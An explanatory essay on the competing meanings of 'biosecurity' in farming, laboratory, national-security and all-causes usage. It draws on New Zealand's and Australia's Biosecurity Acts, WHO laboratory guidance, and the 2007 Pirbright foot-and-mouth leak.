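# What "biosecurity" means: farms, laboratories, national security and translation

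## Safety, security and the senses of "biosecurity"

"Biosecurity" means protection against biological harm, but several professions use the word for different kinds of protection. A pig farmer practises biosecurity by making visitors change their boots at the gate, a laboratory manager by locking the freezer that holds the anthrax, and a defence official by planning for a germ attack on a city. The related word "biosafety" has two settled meanings of its own, and Koblentz pointed out in *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (2010) that some languages have only one word for both biosafety and biosecurity. Laws, treaties and official guidance depend on these terms, so it matters which meaning a writer intended and which one a translator chose. A similar problem arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where governments and companies disagree about where "AI safety" ends and "AI security" begins.

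### Accidents and adversaries

In casual English, "safety" and "security" are often interchangeable. People who need to distinguish them, mostly engineers and officials, usually do so by asking whether anyone means to cause the damage. Menon and Vidalis, who write about safety-critical computer systems, follow this convention, using "safety" for accidental failures that lead to harm and "security" for malicious attack. A car, for example, has seat belts for safety and door locks for security.

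Safety and security require different ways of thinking because a thief, unlike a crack, may plan around inspections. Menon and Vidalis note that the two fields therefore use different techniques for assessing threats and different criteria for accepting a risk. The aims of the two fields sometimes conflict. For example, a fire officer wants an exit that anyone can push open, while a guard would rather keep the same door locked.

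English speakers often break the convention that "safety" concerns accidents and "security" concerns deliberate harm. Some safety engineers treat sabotage as one more cause of loss, which makes security part of safety. "Food security" means having enough to eat and "job security" means keeping one's job, and neither involves an attacker. Many biosecurity measures likewise aren't aimed at deliberate harm.

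### The laboratory pair

In a laboratory, biosafety means measures against accidental infection by, or release of, pathogens and toxins, while biosecurity means protecting them from theft, loss, misuse or deliberate release. Koblentz gives the usual mnemonic: "biosafety protects people from germs, whereas biosecurity protects germs from people." Beeckman and Rüdelsheim (2020), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, quote a version from the US National Research Council that describes both the bugs and the people as bad.

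Day-to-day biosafety is mostly containment, meaning the working habits, equipment and building design that keep an organism away from staff, neighbours and the environment. Much of the international guidance that Beeckman and Rüdelsheim review sorts organisms into risk groups, often four, and recommends stricter containment for those that pose a higher risk. When containment fails, people may fall ill. *The Definitions, Uses, and Implications of Biosecurity* (Rappert, 2009) cites cases from 2003 and 2004 in which people caught SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing after inadequate training and poor practice.

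ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, divides laboratory biosecurity into physical security (who can enter the building and reach the biological agents), personnel reliability (whether staff are suitable for sensitive work) and information security.

The mnemonic is inexact in a few places. Biosafety protects cattle and the environment as well as people, and biosecurity seldom protects germs for their own sake, since the worry is what somebody could do with them. The line between accident and intent is also less clear than the mnemonic suggests. The World Health Organization (WHO) listed loss beside theft and misuse in its 2006 definition, and a technician can lose a vial by accident. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) blurs the line further. Its foreword puts unintentional release under biosafety and intended release under biosecurity, but its glossary entry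 for biosecurity includes "intentional or accidental unauthorized access", and a reader could fairly take the rest of that sentence to include accidental release too.

The blurred distinction between biosafety and biosecurity does little harm among laboratory staff, because the same people often do both jobs. *What is Biosafety & Biosecurity?*, a page from ABSA, the American professional association for biological safety, describes a single profession with both sets of duties. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim report that institutions often manage the two through one risk-management programme. The goals can still conflict, since a door sign naming the virus inside helps burglars as well as firefighters.

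### The other biosafety

Outside the laboratory, "biosafety" often means the safe handling, transfer and use of genetically modified organisms. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty that governments adopted in Montreal in January 2000, uses the word in this sense. The treaty text, which the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity published in 2000 as the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, describes biosafety as the need to protect human health and the environment from possible adverse effects of the products of modern biotechnology. The treaty applies to "living modified organisms", meaning any living thing with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. Viruses count as living things under the treaty.

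Suppose a company wants to export modified maize seed for sowing. Under the treaty's central procedure, advance informed agreement, the importing country must receive a notification before the first shipment. The country has 90 days from receiving the notification to acknowledge it, and 270 days to approve the import (with or without conditions), prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. A failure to reply does not count as consent, and the country may act to avoid harm even without scientific certainty about it.

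Every step in that sequence is deliberate, from the exporter shipping the seed to the farmer sowing it. The sequence counts as a safety issue only because nobody intends the side effects. The treaty also exempts organisms meant for contained use, such as in a laboratory, from advance informed agreement if the work meets the importing country's standards. The treaty's main mechanism therefore largely excludes laboratories, the whole subject of the other kind of biosafety.

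People understand "biosafety" differently depending on their job. Zmorzynska and Hunger (2008), in *Restricting the role of biosecurity*, observe that laboratory workers think first of containment, while people in consumer and environmental protection think of modified crops. Reference works may include only one of these meanings. The *Biosafety* entry in a United Nations thesaurus, which gives equivalents in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, has a scope note that mentions only living modified organisms and their products. A translator who relied on this entry alone would not learn that the term also applies to laboratories.

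### Four senses of "biosecurity"

"Biosecurity" is harder to define. Beeckman and Rüdelsheim list seven definitions. One comes from a dictionary, two concern biological materials of the kind laboratories hold, and the other four concern pests, animal disease or food. None is specifically about biological attack, though a defence ministry might well think of that first. Most uses of the word fit one of four senses.

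| Sense | What is protected | From what | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm and border | Livestock, crops, native species, and the economy that depends on them | Pests, diseases and unwanted organisms, whatever brings them | Farmers, vets, quarantine inspectors, agriculture and environment ministries |
| Laboratory | Pathogens and toxins in laboratories, and through them the public | Theft, loss, misuse, deliberate release | Laboratory managers and staff, biosafety and biosecurity officers, regulators |
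| National-security | A country's people, animals and crops | The deliberate use of biology to cause harm | Defence and security agencies, health authorities, overseers of research |
| All-causes | People, animals, plants and states | Natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together | All of the above, with public health services |

The farm and border sense of "biosecurity" does not follow from the contrast between accidents and attackers, since a threat such as a fungus has no intentions. *What is a biosecurity measure?*, a proposal for animal production, defines such a measure as a segregation, hygiene or management procedure that lowers the chance of a pathogen entering, surviving in or spreading from a farm or area. The definition does not mention motive. It excludes preventive and curative treatment of animals, which seems to leave out vaccination. Other definitions are broader. New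 Zealand's government includes people's health, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, in a definition that Koblentz quotes, includes the introduction and release of genetically modified organisms. Under that last definition, the shipment of maize seed is a matter of biosecurity as well as of Cartagena biosafety.

NTI's *What is Biosecurity* defines the word in its national-security sense, as the policies and practices that guard against "the deliberate misuse of biology to cause harm", and expressly leaves accidents to biosafety. NTI is an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. This sense covers knowledge and techniques as well as stored pathogens. Koblentz, who also counts four definitions, gives the oversight of "dual-use" research its own definition. Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results somebody could use to cause harm. Its oversight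 fits within the national-security sense, because the fear is still of deliberate misuse.

Koblentz argues for the all-causes sense. He reasons that grouping all biological threats under one heading lets specialists who seldom meet work on common strategies, and reveals cases where a measure against one threat raises the risk of another. He acknowledges that policymakers may find it harder to set priorities among so many dangers, and that too many constituencies may try to influence the same policy. He also doubts that the broad definition will replace the narrower ones, and suggests using adjectives to distinguish them, as in "agricultural biosecurity" and "laboratory biosecurity".

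Zmorzynska and Hunger would instead confine the word to keeping dangerous agents and scientific work out of terrorist hands. They object that once officials label public health as "security", they may make it more secretive and steer money towards whatever frightens security planners. They cite a study by the Sunshine Project, which found that US funding for research on bacterial agents of security concern rose about 25-fold between 1999 and 2004, while funding for HIV and tuberculosis research fell by 20 per cent. This large shift came in the years around the 2001 anthrax letters, so the figures cannot show how much of it was due to the label rather than the attack.

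### One virus, four events

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. It very rarely affects people. In a country free of the disease, a single research laboratory might hold the only stock of the virus.

**The virus arrives in imported meat.** A traveller brings home a sausage made from an infected animal, and pigs eat the scraps and fall ill. Inspectors search luggage to prevent this, and the farm and border sense covers it fully. The all-causes sense also covers it, as a natural outbreak. The laboratory sense does not, because no laboratory was involved. Nor does the national-security sense, because the traveller did not intend to start an epidemic, even if they broke an import rule on purpose.

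If a laboratory pipe cracks and water carrying a virus reaches a neighbouring pasture, laboratory biosafety has failed. On the usual definitions, the laboratory sense of biosecurity does not cover the leak, because nobody stole, misused or deliberately released anything. NTI's version of the national-security sense explicitly excludes accidents. The farm and border sense covers the leak, since a vet isolating the herd takes much the same steps wherever the virus came from. The all-causes sense covers it too. Two officials could therefore disagree about whether the leak was a breach of biosecurity and both be using the word correctly.

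A similar case occurred in Britain in 2007. An official inquiry concluded that an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease had very probably started at the Pirbright research site, and no one suggested that it was deliberate. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, nevertheless titled its report *Final Report on Potential Breaches of Biosecurity at the Pirbright Site 2007*. Rappert takes the title as evidence that people use "biosafety" and "biosecurity" interchangeably even about laboratories. That may be so, but the title also fits the farm and border sense of "biosecurity", because the disease had spread among livestock.

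**Someone steals the virus.** An employee walking out with a vial is the central case for the laboratory sense. The national-security sense also covers the theft if the thief or a buyer means to do harm, but an employee who only wants to sell the strain to a rival vaccine company falls outside NTI's definition. The all-causes sense covers the theft when there is a prospect of misuse. It may cover the commercial theft too, because the US National Academies' definition, which Koblentz takes as his model, extends to "inappropriate" use. The farm and border sense does not yet apply, because no animal has been exposed to the virus and the search for the vial is a police matter.

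**Someone spreads the virus on purpose** to ruin the country's meat exports. The national-security sense covers this even if no person falls ill, because a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which Rappert quotes, names livestock and crops alongside people as targets of malicious use. The all-causes sense also covers it, as does the farm and border sense, because the farmers face the same outbreak and need the same controls on movement. Whether the laboratory sense applies depends on where the attacker got the virus. The laboratory's biosecurity failed if the virus came from its freezer, but may not have failed if the virus came from a sick cow abroad.

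## New Zealand's Biosecurity Act and biosecurity at farms and borders

The farm and border sense of "biosecurity" is the oldest of the four for which there is firm evidence. Rappert thinks the word used to refer most often to keeping livestock and crops free from disease, mostly disease caught from other livestock or crops. New Zealand, an island country that depends heavily on farm exports, wrote this sense into law with its Biosecurity Act in 1993. It now has a Minister for Biosecurity, who deals with fruit flies and cattle disease rather than biological weapons.

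### What the Act covers

The long title of New Zealand's *Biosecurity Act 1993* (Parliamentary Counsel Office, 1993) gives the law's subject as "the exclusion, eradication, and effective management of pests and unwanted organisms". Section 2 defines four phrases that contain the word "biosecurity" but not the word itself. For example, a "biosecurity clearance" lets goods into the country, and "biosecurity law" means the Act together with the rules that officials make under it. Readers have to work out what biosecurity is from what those officials do. Parliament has amended the Act heavily, above all in 2012, so the provisions in force in April 2025 differ a good deal from the original ones.

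The Act defines "organism" broadly to include microbes, eggs and seeds, genetic material that can copy itself, and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, but not human beings. Two narrower categories determine which organisms officials may act against. An "unwanted organism" is one that a chief technical officer, a senior government specialist, believes could cause unwanted harm to natural and physical resources or to human health. A "pest" is an organism listed as a pest in a formal pest management plan, so the same weed can be a pest in one region but not in another.

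If scientists generally accept that an organism probably causes a set of symptoms, the Biosecurity Act applies as though they had proved it, so officials don't have to wait for certainty.

### At the border

Under the Act, the captain of a ship or aircraft bound for New Zealand must notify the government before arrival and, where possible, head for an approved port. Nobody may take "risk goods" off the craft without an inspector's permission. Risk goods are anything that one could reasonably suspect of carrying a harmful organism, such as apples, a muddy tent or a used tractor. Passengers must open their bags if an inspector asks.

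A commercial mango importer must meet an import health standard, a set of requirements for a type of goods from a particular country or group of countries. To write one, a chief technical officer assesses which organisms the goods might bring in, how likely that is, and how those organisms might affect people, the environment and the economy. The officer then consults other departments and interested parties. The requirements must also fit the World Trade Organization's agreement on health measures in trade, which limits the use of disease as a pretext for keeping out foreign competitors. Goods without a clearance go to an approved facility, where officials may inspect, treat or destroy them.

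Much of what inspectors look for arrives unintentionally. The brown marmorated stink bug, for instance, attacks fruit and vegetables and hides in cargo. The Bioeconomy Science Institute's *Stopping tiny hitchhikers* reports that surveillance in New Zealand's ports stops about 40 live stink bugs a year in cargo vessels, and that the insect could cost horticulture up to $2 billion a year. The institute is promoting its own research, and $2 billion is an upper limit, but even a small fraction of that would pay for a lot of inspection.

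### Forgotten or smuggled

A border inspector has the same reason to destroy infested fruit whether a traveller brought it in by accident or on purpose. Suppose two travellers land in Auckland, each carrying a mango with fruit fly larvae inside. One forgot the mango was in her bag, and the other hid his in a sock. If either mango ends up on a compost heap, the flies may breed, and growers may lose their export markets.

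The travellers' intentions affect only the punishment. Under the Act, a traveller who wrongly declares that she has none of the listed goods commits a strict liability offence, so the prosecutor does not have to prove intent. She has a defence if an accident or something else outside her control caused the error and she took all reasonable precautions, which would be hard to argue about a mango she packed herself. The maximum fine is $1,000. The man with the sock has knowingly made a false declaration. If he gets the mango out of the airport, he also knowingly possesses "unauthorised goods". Each of these offences carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both.

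Even for the serious offences, the prosecutor only has to show that the man knew he was breaking the rules, not that he wanted to harm anyone. His knowledge does not affect the mango's legal status, because goods that an inspector cleared on the basis of false or incomplete information are unauthorised whether the traveller lied or made a mistake.

The Act mentions sabotage as an excuse for a breach. A court may not impose a civil penalty on a company if the breach resulted from sabotage, a natural disaster or a mechanical failure, the company could not have foreseen or prevented the event, and it then took reasonable steps to limit the damage. A law on biological attack would be mainly about the saboteur, but this provision groups sabotage with other events outside the company's control.

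New Zealanders sometimes describe pests in military terms. The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an independent watchdog, compared the country's position with the air war of 1940 and called biosecurity "every bit as important as national security". The invaders in this comparison were microscopic organisms, plants, and insects and other arthropods.

### Once something gets in

In the 1990s a New Zealand gardener noticed an unfamiliar caterpillar. Government scientists identified it as the larva of the white-spotted tussock moth, which they considered a serious threat to horticulture, plantation forests and native beech. The moth had spread over only a few square miles, and the authorities decided to exterminate it. They did not need to know how it had arrived to make that decision. The campaign, Operation Ever Green, cost NZ$12 million and ended in 1998.

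The Act requires anyone who finds what looks like an organism not normally seen in New Zealand to report it. Failing to report it is an offence if the person knew, or should have known, that it was unusual. In this kind of emergency, a minister who suspects that a pest is present but can't yet confirm it may order provisional controls for up to 60 days and extend them once for up to 60 more. The minister may also exempt an eradication attempt from parts of the country's main environmental planning law for 20 working days, but the government must afterwards remedy or reduce any damage that law would have covered.

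According to the Environment Guide's *Biosecurity Act 1993*, the Ministry for Primary Industries runs border control, national surveillance and the response to newly arrived pests, and shares other duties with regional councils and other departments. Work on established pests is slower and more local. Regional pest plans can include "good neighbour rules", which require landowners to control a pest that would otherwise spread and impose costs on their neighbours.

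*Biosecurity* (2016), an encyclopaedia entry by Glanville, Firestone and More, defines the subject as managing the risks that invasive species pose to health, agriculture and the natural and built environments. One of the ethical problems it lists is the effect on individuals of measures taken for the public good. A farmer, for example, may have to send healthy cattle to slaughter to protect the national herd.

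### On a single farm

On a farm, biosecurity mostly means routines that stop disease moving between animals. Wild ducks, for example, can spread bird flu through their droppings, so a poultry farmer worried about it keeps her hens indoors or under netting during outbreaks and gives them mains water rather than pond water. She houses her own ducks separately from the hens, because ducks may carry the virus without looking ill. She keeps new birds apart from the rest for a few weeks so that any infection has time to show. Before the next flock arrives, she cleans and disinfects the empty shed.

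Mud and droppings shield germs and weaken many disinfectants, so visitors should scrub their boots before stepping into a disinfectant footbath. Many farms instead lend visitors boots and overalls that never leave the site. Visitors may also have to sign a book, which helps vets trace contacts after an outbreak, and some farms turn away anyone who has recently been near other poultry. France requires poultry keepers to take precautions of this kind.

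These rules classify people by where they have been, regardless of their intentions. A vet who has come straight from a sick flock poses a greater disease risk to the hens than a thief who has had no contact with poultry. The farmer may also be trying to keep out a disease that is already common in her district, whereas the border inspector is mainly concerned with organisms not yet present in the country.

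### The FAO's wide definition

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses "biosecurity" to mean much more than protecting farms or borders. In 2007 it published a biosecurity toolkit to help governments manage related risks together. Its definition, which NTI quotes, covers "analysing and managing relevant risks to human, animal and plant life and health", along with associated risks to the environment.

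The entry for *biosecurity* (2019) in AGROVOC, the FAO's multilingual thesaurus, divides the subject into food safety, plant life and health, and animal life and health. It expressly includes modified organisms, diseases that pass from animals to people, and the management of invasive species. One practical argument for this breadth is that a single shipment of live chickens could bring in salmonella that makes diners ill, a virus that kills other poultry, and weed seeds in the bedding. If a government has three separate inspectorates, all three may examine the same crate, or each may assume that another has done it.

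The inclusion of modified organisms also matched how some people already used the word. Rappert describes a workshop for scientists in Kampala, Uganda, in March 2008, where many participants understood "biosecurity" to mean controls on genetically modified food crops. The organisers mostly wanted to discuss the security of laboratory work, a fairly new meaning to this audience.

New Zealand approves new organisms, including genetically modified ones, under a separate 1996 law, which the Biosecurity Act refers to where the two overlap. A New Zealand official and an FAO official could therefore agree that a genetically modified maize plant needs regulation but disagree about whether that regulation is "biosecurity".

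Even reference works within the UN system define biosecurity differently. The English definition in AGROVOC covers risks "associated with food and agriculture". The glossary of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, includes a definition from an FAO legal database that covers risks associated with the environment, "including food and agriculture", so the FAO's whole field is only part of the scope of the definition. The same glossary lists two definitions about keeping dangerous pathogens from malicious users, without indicating which to use.

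In AGROVOC, the FAO's thesaurus, the English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese definitions of "biosecurity" all concern food and agriculture. The Turkish definition instead uses the laboratory sense of the word. It describes measures that institutions and staff take to prevent unauthorised access to valuable biological materials, and their theft and misuse, and does not mention pests.

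### Australia adds human disease

Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015, which took effect in 2016, replaced a Quarantine Act of 1908. Like New Zealand's Act, it deals with pests and with diseases of animals and plants, and it also has a chapter on human health. The government can list human diseases, and officials can order a person who may have one to isolate or undergo a medical examination. In March 2020 the Governor-General declared a "human biosecurity emergency" over COVID-19, and the health minister used the resulting powers to stop most Australians from leaving the country. The emergency lasted until April 2022.

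Under New Zealand's Act, harm to human health is a reason for acting against an organism, so the Act could cover a mosquito that carries dengue fever. But the Act does not class human beings as "organisms" or "goods", and it leaves the country's Health Act 1956 intact. New Zealand fought COVID-19 mainly with the Health Act and a special law of 2020. Isolating a passenger with a cough was therefore a public health matter in Auckland, whereas Sydney treated it as a biosecurity matter, although the virus and the reasons for isolation were the same.

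Some Australian academics had gone further before the new law. In February 2008, Rappert attended a symposium that Australia's National Centre for Biosecurity hosted with the University of Sydney. Its topics included laboratory locks, biological weapons and outbreaks among farm animals. He noticed that speakers did not agree on whether "biosecurity" named a worry or a goal. Some talked about threats from new research, and others about tests and sensors that would make people safe.

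New Zealand's and Australia's laws have remained similar on routine border work. Since October 2023, New Zealand has required operators of commercial craft carrying 20 or more passengers to tell passengers about biosecurity law before they arrive. The Biosecurity Act cites a section of the Australian statute for comparison.

Australia's Act remained in force in 2025, while New Zealand was preparing to revise its own. According to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Proposed amendments to the Biosecurity Act* (2025), the government scheduled an amendment bill for 2026, and the changes could become law in late 2027 at the earliest. The Inside Government article *Public backs modernised biosecurity system, says Minister* lists higher fines for passengers with undeclared high-risk goods and more flexible import requirements among the proposals. In a statement that Scoop published as *$60 Billion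 Industry Protected With Biosecurity Improvements*, the minister, Andrew Hoggard, said the changes Cabinet had agreed to included letting the government vary minimum compensation entitlements by regulation. He dropped a plan to extend controls on biofouling, the growth of sea life on ships' hulls, beyond New Zealand's territorial waters.

Hoggard also wants officials to write import health standards faster. In *Reform Of Import Health Systems Begins*, another statement on Scoop, he argued that a framework more than 30 years old was struggling to keep up with modern trade. A bill to amend the separate law on new organisms went to Parliament on 11 May 2026, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill* page.

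### When the word first appeared

New Zealand's Biosecurity Act received assent on 26 August 1993 and came into force on 1 October that year. The original text probably used the word "biosecurity" too, not just the title, since the definition of "biosecurity clearance" has no note of a later amendment. Zmorzynska and Hunger, who want to confine the word to protection against terrorists, were therefore wrong to write in 2008 that it was unheard of before 1995. They made a claim about the word in general, though their date might still be roughly right for writing on arms control.

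It is unclear how much older the word is than the Act. NTI dates one of the first definitions to agriculture in the 1980s, and says nobody used the term in any context until about four decades ago. That is plausible, because legislators seldom name a major statute with a word nobody has heard, but NTI cites no farming manual or article from that decade. There is also a claim that the word goes back nearly a hundred years, to the control of livestock health, but this may confuse the word with the practice. Farmers were isolating sick animals long before anyone called it biosecurity, so an old description of quarantine would support the claim only if it used the word.

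The safest conclusion is that "biosecurity" was in official use by August 1993 and probably in agricultural use some years earlier. A dated poultry or livestock publication could settle whether NTI has the right decade. Supporting the longer history would require a text from the 1920s or 1930s.

### Research with weapons potential

Treasa Dunworth, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, wrote the New Zealand chapter of *Biosecurity* (2009), edited by Rappert and Gould. She had earlier worked for the international organisation that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Rappert writes in the introduction that New Zealand's scientists appear to have entirely ignored the debate about dual-use research. Dunworth considered protecting the country's natural biological resources far more pressing than the threat from such research or from biological weapons.

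Discussion of biosecurity in New Zealand seems to have focused on pests. The Science Media Centre's *Biosecurity* (2009), a briefing for New Zealand journalists, covered farm pests, the spread of an invasive river alga and the use of genetic sampling. *Biology is not Alone* (2015) argues that biosecurity needs economists, engineers and psychologists as well as biologists, but to manage invasive species. Even PHF Science, the country's institute for public health and forensic science, describes biosecurity as keeping out, controlling or eliminating pests and diseases in *Why science is the link that makes biosecurity work for New Zealand* (2025).

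Rappert gives almost the opposite explanation, linking the neglect to the word's close association with bioterrorism, which people in New Zealand did not see as a significant risk. If pests were the distraction, scientists who heard "biosecurity" never thought of terrorists. Both explanations may be true of different people. A press briefing and a paper on invasive species show how pest specialists used the word, but not how virologists understood it.

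The government did not share the scientists' indifference. Rappert, drawing on Dunworth's chapter, reports that New Zealand's doubts about bioterrorism had not weakened its commitment to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, or to UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep them from terrorists and other private groups.

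## The WHO's laboratory guidance and biosecurity as protection against theft

A footnote in *Biorisk management* (2006), a WHO guide for laboratories, quotes New Zealand's phrase about excluding, eradicating and managing pests. WHO cited it as one of several meanings that "biosecurity" had acquired among vets, ecologists, farmers, arms controllers and public health officials, and added that translators were inconsistent about the word. WHO therefore worked with the FAO and the World Organisation for Animal Health on a definition of "laboratory biosecurity" that applied only to laboratories, although both partners used "biosecurity" much more broadly in their own work on food and farming.

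Under this definition, laboratory biosecurity means protecting, controlling and accounting for "valuable biological materials" to prevent unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional release.

### Valuable materials

A material is "valuable" if the people who own, use, look after or regulate it think it needs special oversight, whether to protect the public from it or to protect its economic or historical value. Pathogens and toxins had received the most attention, but WHO also listed vaccine strains, the yeasts and bacteria used by bakers and brewers, pieces of DNA, and samples from other planets. Laboratory biosecurity could therefore include protecting a harmless brewing yeast from theft by a competitor.

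WHO also wanted laboratories to preserve some microbes for future scientists, who might need an old strain to check a published result. The mnemonic about protecting germs from people is close to literally true only in this case.

Most material in laboratory freezers doesn't qualify as valuable. WHO thought most cultures belonged to ad hoc collections that nobody looked after once the collector had finished the analysis, changed subject or left, and it advised laboratories to destroy them. It expected only a small subset of the valuable materials to justify detailed accounting or heavy spending. The managers and scientists in charge make that judgement, so two laboratories with the same bacterium may guard it differently.

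### Vials, doors and parcels

The WHO used "control" to mean the engineering and procedures that ensure people use a material only as intended. "Accountability" meant formally linking each material to a person who is responsible for it. Both depend on a lot of record-keeping.

Suppose a veterinary laboratory keeps 40 vials of a virus in a freezer. Its inventory gives each vial's location and names the person responsible, and someone regularly checks it against the freezer's contents. If a check finds only 39 vials, staff follow a written procedure for reporting and investigating the discrepancy.

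The inventory counts containers, not the amount of virus in them. WHO considered it generally unrealistic to track exact quantities, because live microbes can multiply a millionfold within hours and are harder to detect and measure than chemicals or nuclear material. The count would therefore stay the same if a technician took a drop from one vial and grew more virus at home.

Access controls partly fill that gap. The laboratory keeps a list of the people who may enter the room and handle the virus, after checking their training and suitability. It also needs rules for visitors, contractors and cleaners, and a procedure for removing dismissed employees' access. A log records who came and went, and the locks may get stronger closer to the freezer.

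If a university asks for one of the vials, the laboratory decides who must review the request and records the transfer. The two institutions stay in contact before, during and after the journey, so they notice if the parcel doesn't arrive. Many countries also require import and export permits. If staff destroy the vial instead, they record that, because otherwise someone checking the inventory later could think it was stolen.

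WHO treated laboratory inventories as potentially sensitive information because a list of dangerous viruses and their exact locations would be useful to a thief. It also warned that exaggerating the sensitivity of information could do harm. WHO thought research records might have helped clear some of the suspects in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, though it conceded that laboratory biosecurity might not have stopped the letters.

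### Six events

Only some of the six events in the 2006 definition involve a thief or an attacker. A student who wanders into a restricted room has gained unauthorised access even if she touches nothing. WHO says that loss often results from poor laboratory practice and poor administration. Misuse means inappropriate or illegitimate use despite agreements and treaties. WHO did not separately define diversion, which usually means sending something to an unauthorised place or use.

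WHO applied the word "intentional" only to release in its list of events, leaving accidental release to biosafety. "Protection against theft" is a fair short description of the 2006 sense if it includes protection against carelessness that could let a thief in.

### The 2024 wording

WHO rewrote the definition for the guidance it published in 2024.

| | 2006 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Laboratory biosecurity | Biosecurity |
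| What is protected | Valuable biological materials | Biological material, technology and information, and the equipment, methods, skills and data for handling them |
| Place | Within laboratories | None given in the definition |
| Means | Protection, control and accountability | The same |
| Events | Unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion, intentional release | The same events, but with "intentional or accidental" near the start of the list, "release" without an adjective of its own, and weaponisation added |

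Some of what WHO added to its definition of biosecurity in 2024 had appeared in its earlier documents. The 2006 guide had sections on securing equipment and information, and noted that scientists could rebuild some viruses from their published genetic code. A draft of the fourth edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, which came out in 2020, had already added equipment to the definition.

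With information and data included, theft no longer requires taking physical material. In WHO's risk assessment template, laboratories state what form their most dangerous material takes, and electronic information is one possible answer. Someone could copy a file containing a virus's genetic sequence without removing a vial, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. At the time, Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments* reported recent computer attacks on laboratories in South Africa and Britain.

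Skills are harder to protect, since a laboratory can't lock up what its staff know. WHO suggests screening people who apply for high-risk work by checking their criminal records, money troubles and social media activity, and sometimes by giving them personality tests. It also calls for a committee at each institution to review risky research before it begins and before publication. These measures overlap with the oversight of dual-use research, which belongs to the national-security sense of "biosecurity".

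WHO also replaced "valuable" materials with two new categories, shifting the emphasis from what is worth keeping to what could do harm. "High-consequence material" can cause disease or other significant harm, and "biosecurity-relevant material" is less dangerous, but its loss or misuse could still matter. The brewer's yeast no longer has an obvious place, though it might fit the second category, because WHO mentions economic damage and loss of reputation among the milder consequences of an incident.

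The guidance is less clear about accidents. The glossary entry is ambiguous, and the chapter on risk assessment contradicts itself. WHO writes that accidental release of relevant material "is a biosecurity risk", but later in the same paragraph that laboratory biosecurity concerns threats "outside of accidental exposure or release". WHO's list of typical biosecurity incidents includes "unintended or unauthorized release of biological agents". WHO also counts power cuts as physical security incidents.

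WHO writes that its use of "biosecurity" "largely relates to laboratory activities", and warns readers not to confuse it with the environmental and agricultural sense, so it still excludes a fruit fly at Auckland airport. But WHO also discusses amateurs who do biology at home and journals that publish risky results. The laboratory sense now covers a wider range of things that need protection, and may also cover a wider range of causes.

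### The leak at Pirbright

The 2006 definition was less than a year old when foot-and-mouth disease appeared in cattle in Surrey, England, on 3 August 2007. The farm was a few miles from Pirbright, where the Institute for Animal Health shared a site with two companies, Merial and Stabilitech. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) led the investigation. According to HSE's *UK report into security at Pirbright following foot-and-mouth disease outbreak* (2007), as summarised on a trade website, the cattle had a laboratory strain that does not occur naturally, and all three organisations had been working on it.

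The most likely explanation was a chain of accidents. Live virus probably entered the drains from Merial's premises, according to HSE findings reported in Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). It then escaped through defective pipes and contaminated soil on the site, and vehicles carried the soil towards nearby farms. HSE could not say for certain which laboratory was responsible. Callaghan (2007), who reviewed the regulations afterwards, also described an accidental release as the most likely cause.

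HSE nevertheless put "potential breaches of biosecurity" in the title of its report. A reader who knew only WHO's guidance might expect the report to be about a missing vial or an intruder, but it discusses drains at length. Spratt (2007), who led a separate review of the same outbreak, used "safety" in his title instead.

The title of HSE's *Initial Report On Potential Biosecurity Breaches At Pirbright* (2007) largely repeats the first part of the government's request to HSE. The report records that in August the government asked HSE to investigate "any potential breaches of biosecurity" and whether they might have released a "specified animal pathogen". The latter term comes from a 1998 order meant to keep British livestock and poultry from exposure to certain diseases.

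The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* (2008) quotes HSE's remark that "there is no accepted definition of 'biosecurity'" and notes that HSE settled on a meaning for its own purposes. The failings HSE listed suggest that this meaning was broad. Personnel Today reported that those at the Institute for Animal Health included poor management of contractors, incomplete records of people and vehicles entering, and weak control of access to restricted areas. Stabilitech had no written instructions for some of its procedures.

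Some of these would also count as failings under WHO's 2006 definition. If a laboratory doesn't know who has been inside, it can't tell who might have taken a vial. HSE's chief executive, Geoffrey Podger, called the incomplete records a breach in biosecurity, according to The Scientist's *UK identifies foot and mouth source*, and someone using WHO's definition could agree. But the investigators mainly wanted to know how the virus had reached the cattle, and a lorry with contaminated mud on its wheels could have carried it there without any theft.

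To a livestock specialist, that lorry is an ordinary biosecurity problem. A poultry farm's clean boots and visitors' book make just as much sense at a laboratory that holds foot-and-mouth virus. The main difference is that a farm usually tries to keep disease out, while Pirbright had to keep it in. The Cattle Site's *Five Breaches At Farm Disease Lab* (2007), relaying a BBC story, listed a leaking pipe and drains that couldn't cope with floodwater among the "breaches of bio-security". An official from Defra, the ministry responsible for farming, used the word similarly when the Commons committee challenged him about the site's regulation. He answered that "biosecurity on the site" was the management's responsibility.

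So HSE most likely meant something close to the farm and border sense. Rappert's explanation, that people used "biosafety" and "biosecurity" interchangeably, also has some support. The committee described its inquiry as one into "biosecurity" even though it also covered human pathogens, and it mentioned the 1978 escape of smallpox from a Birmingham laboratory, which had nothing to do with farms. *Biosecurity 101*, a commentary from December 2007, has the subtitle "Pirbright's Lessons in Laboratory Security", although the main lesson was about containment. The farm sense explains why the title seemed natural to people who worked with cattle, but not every use of the word in the debate that followed.

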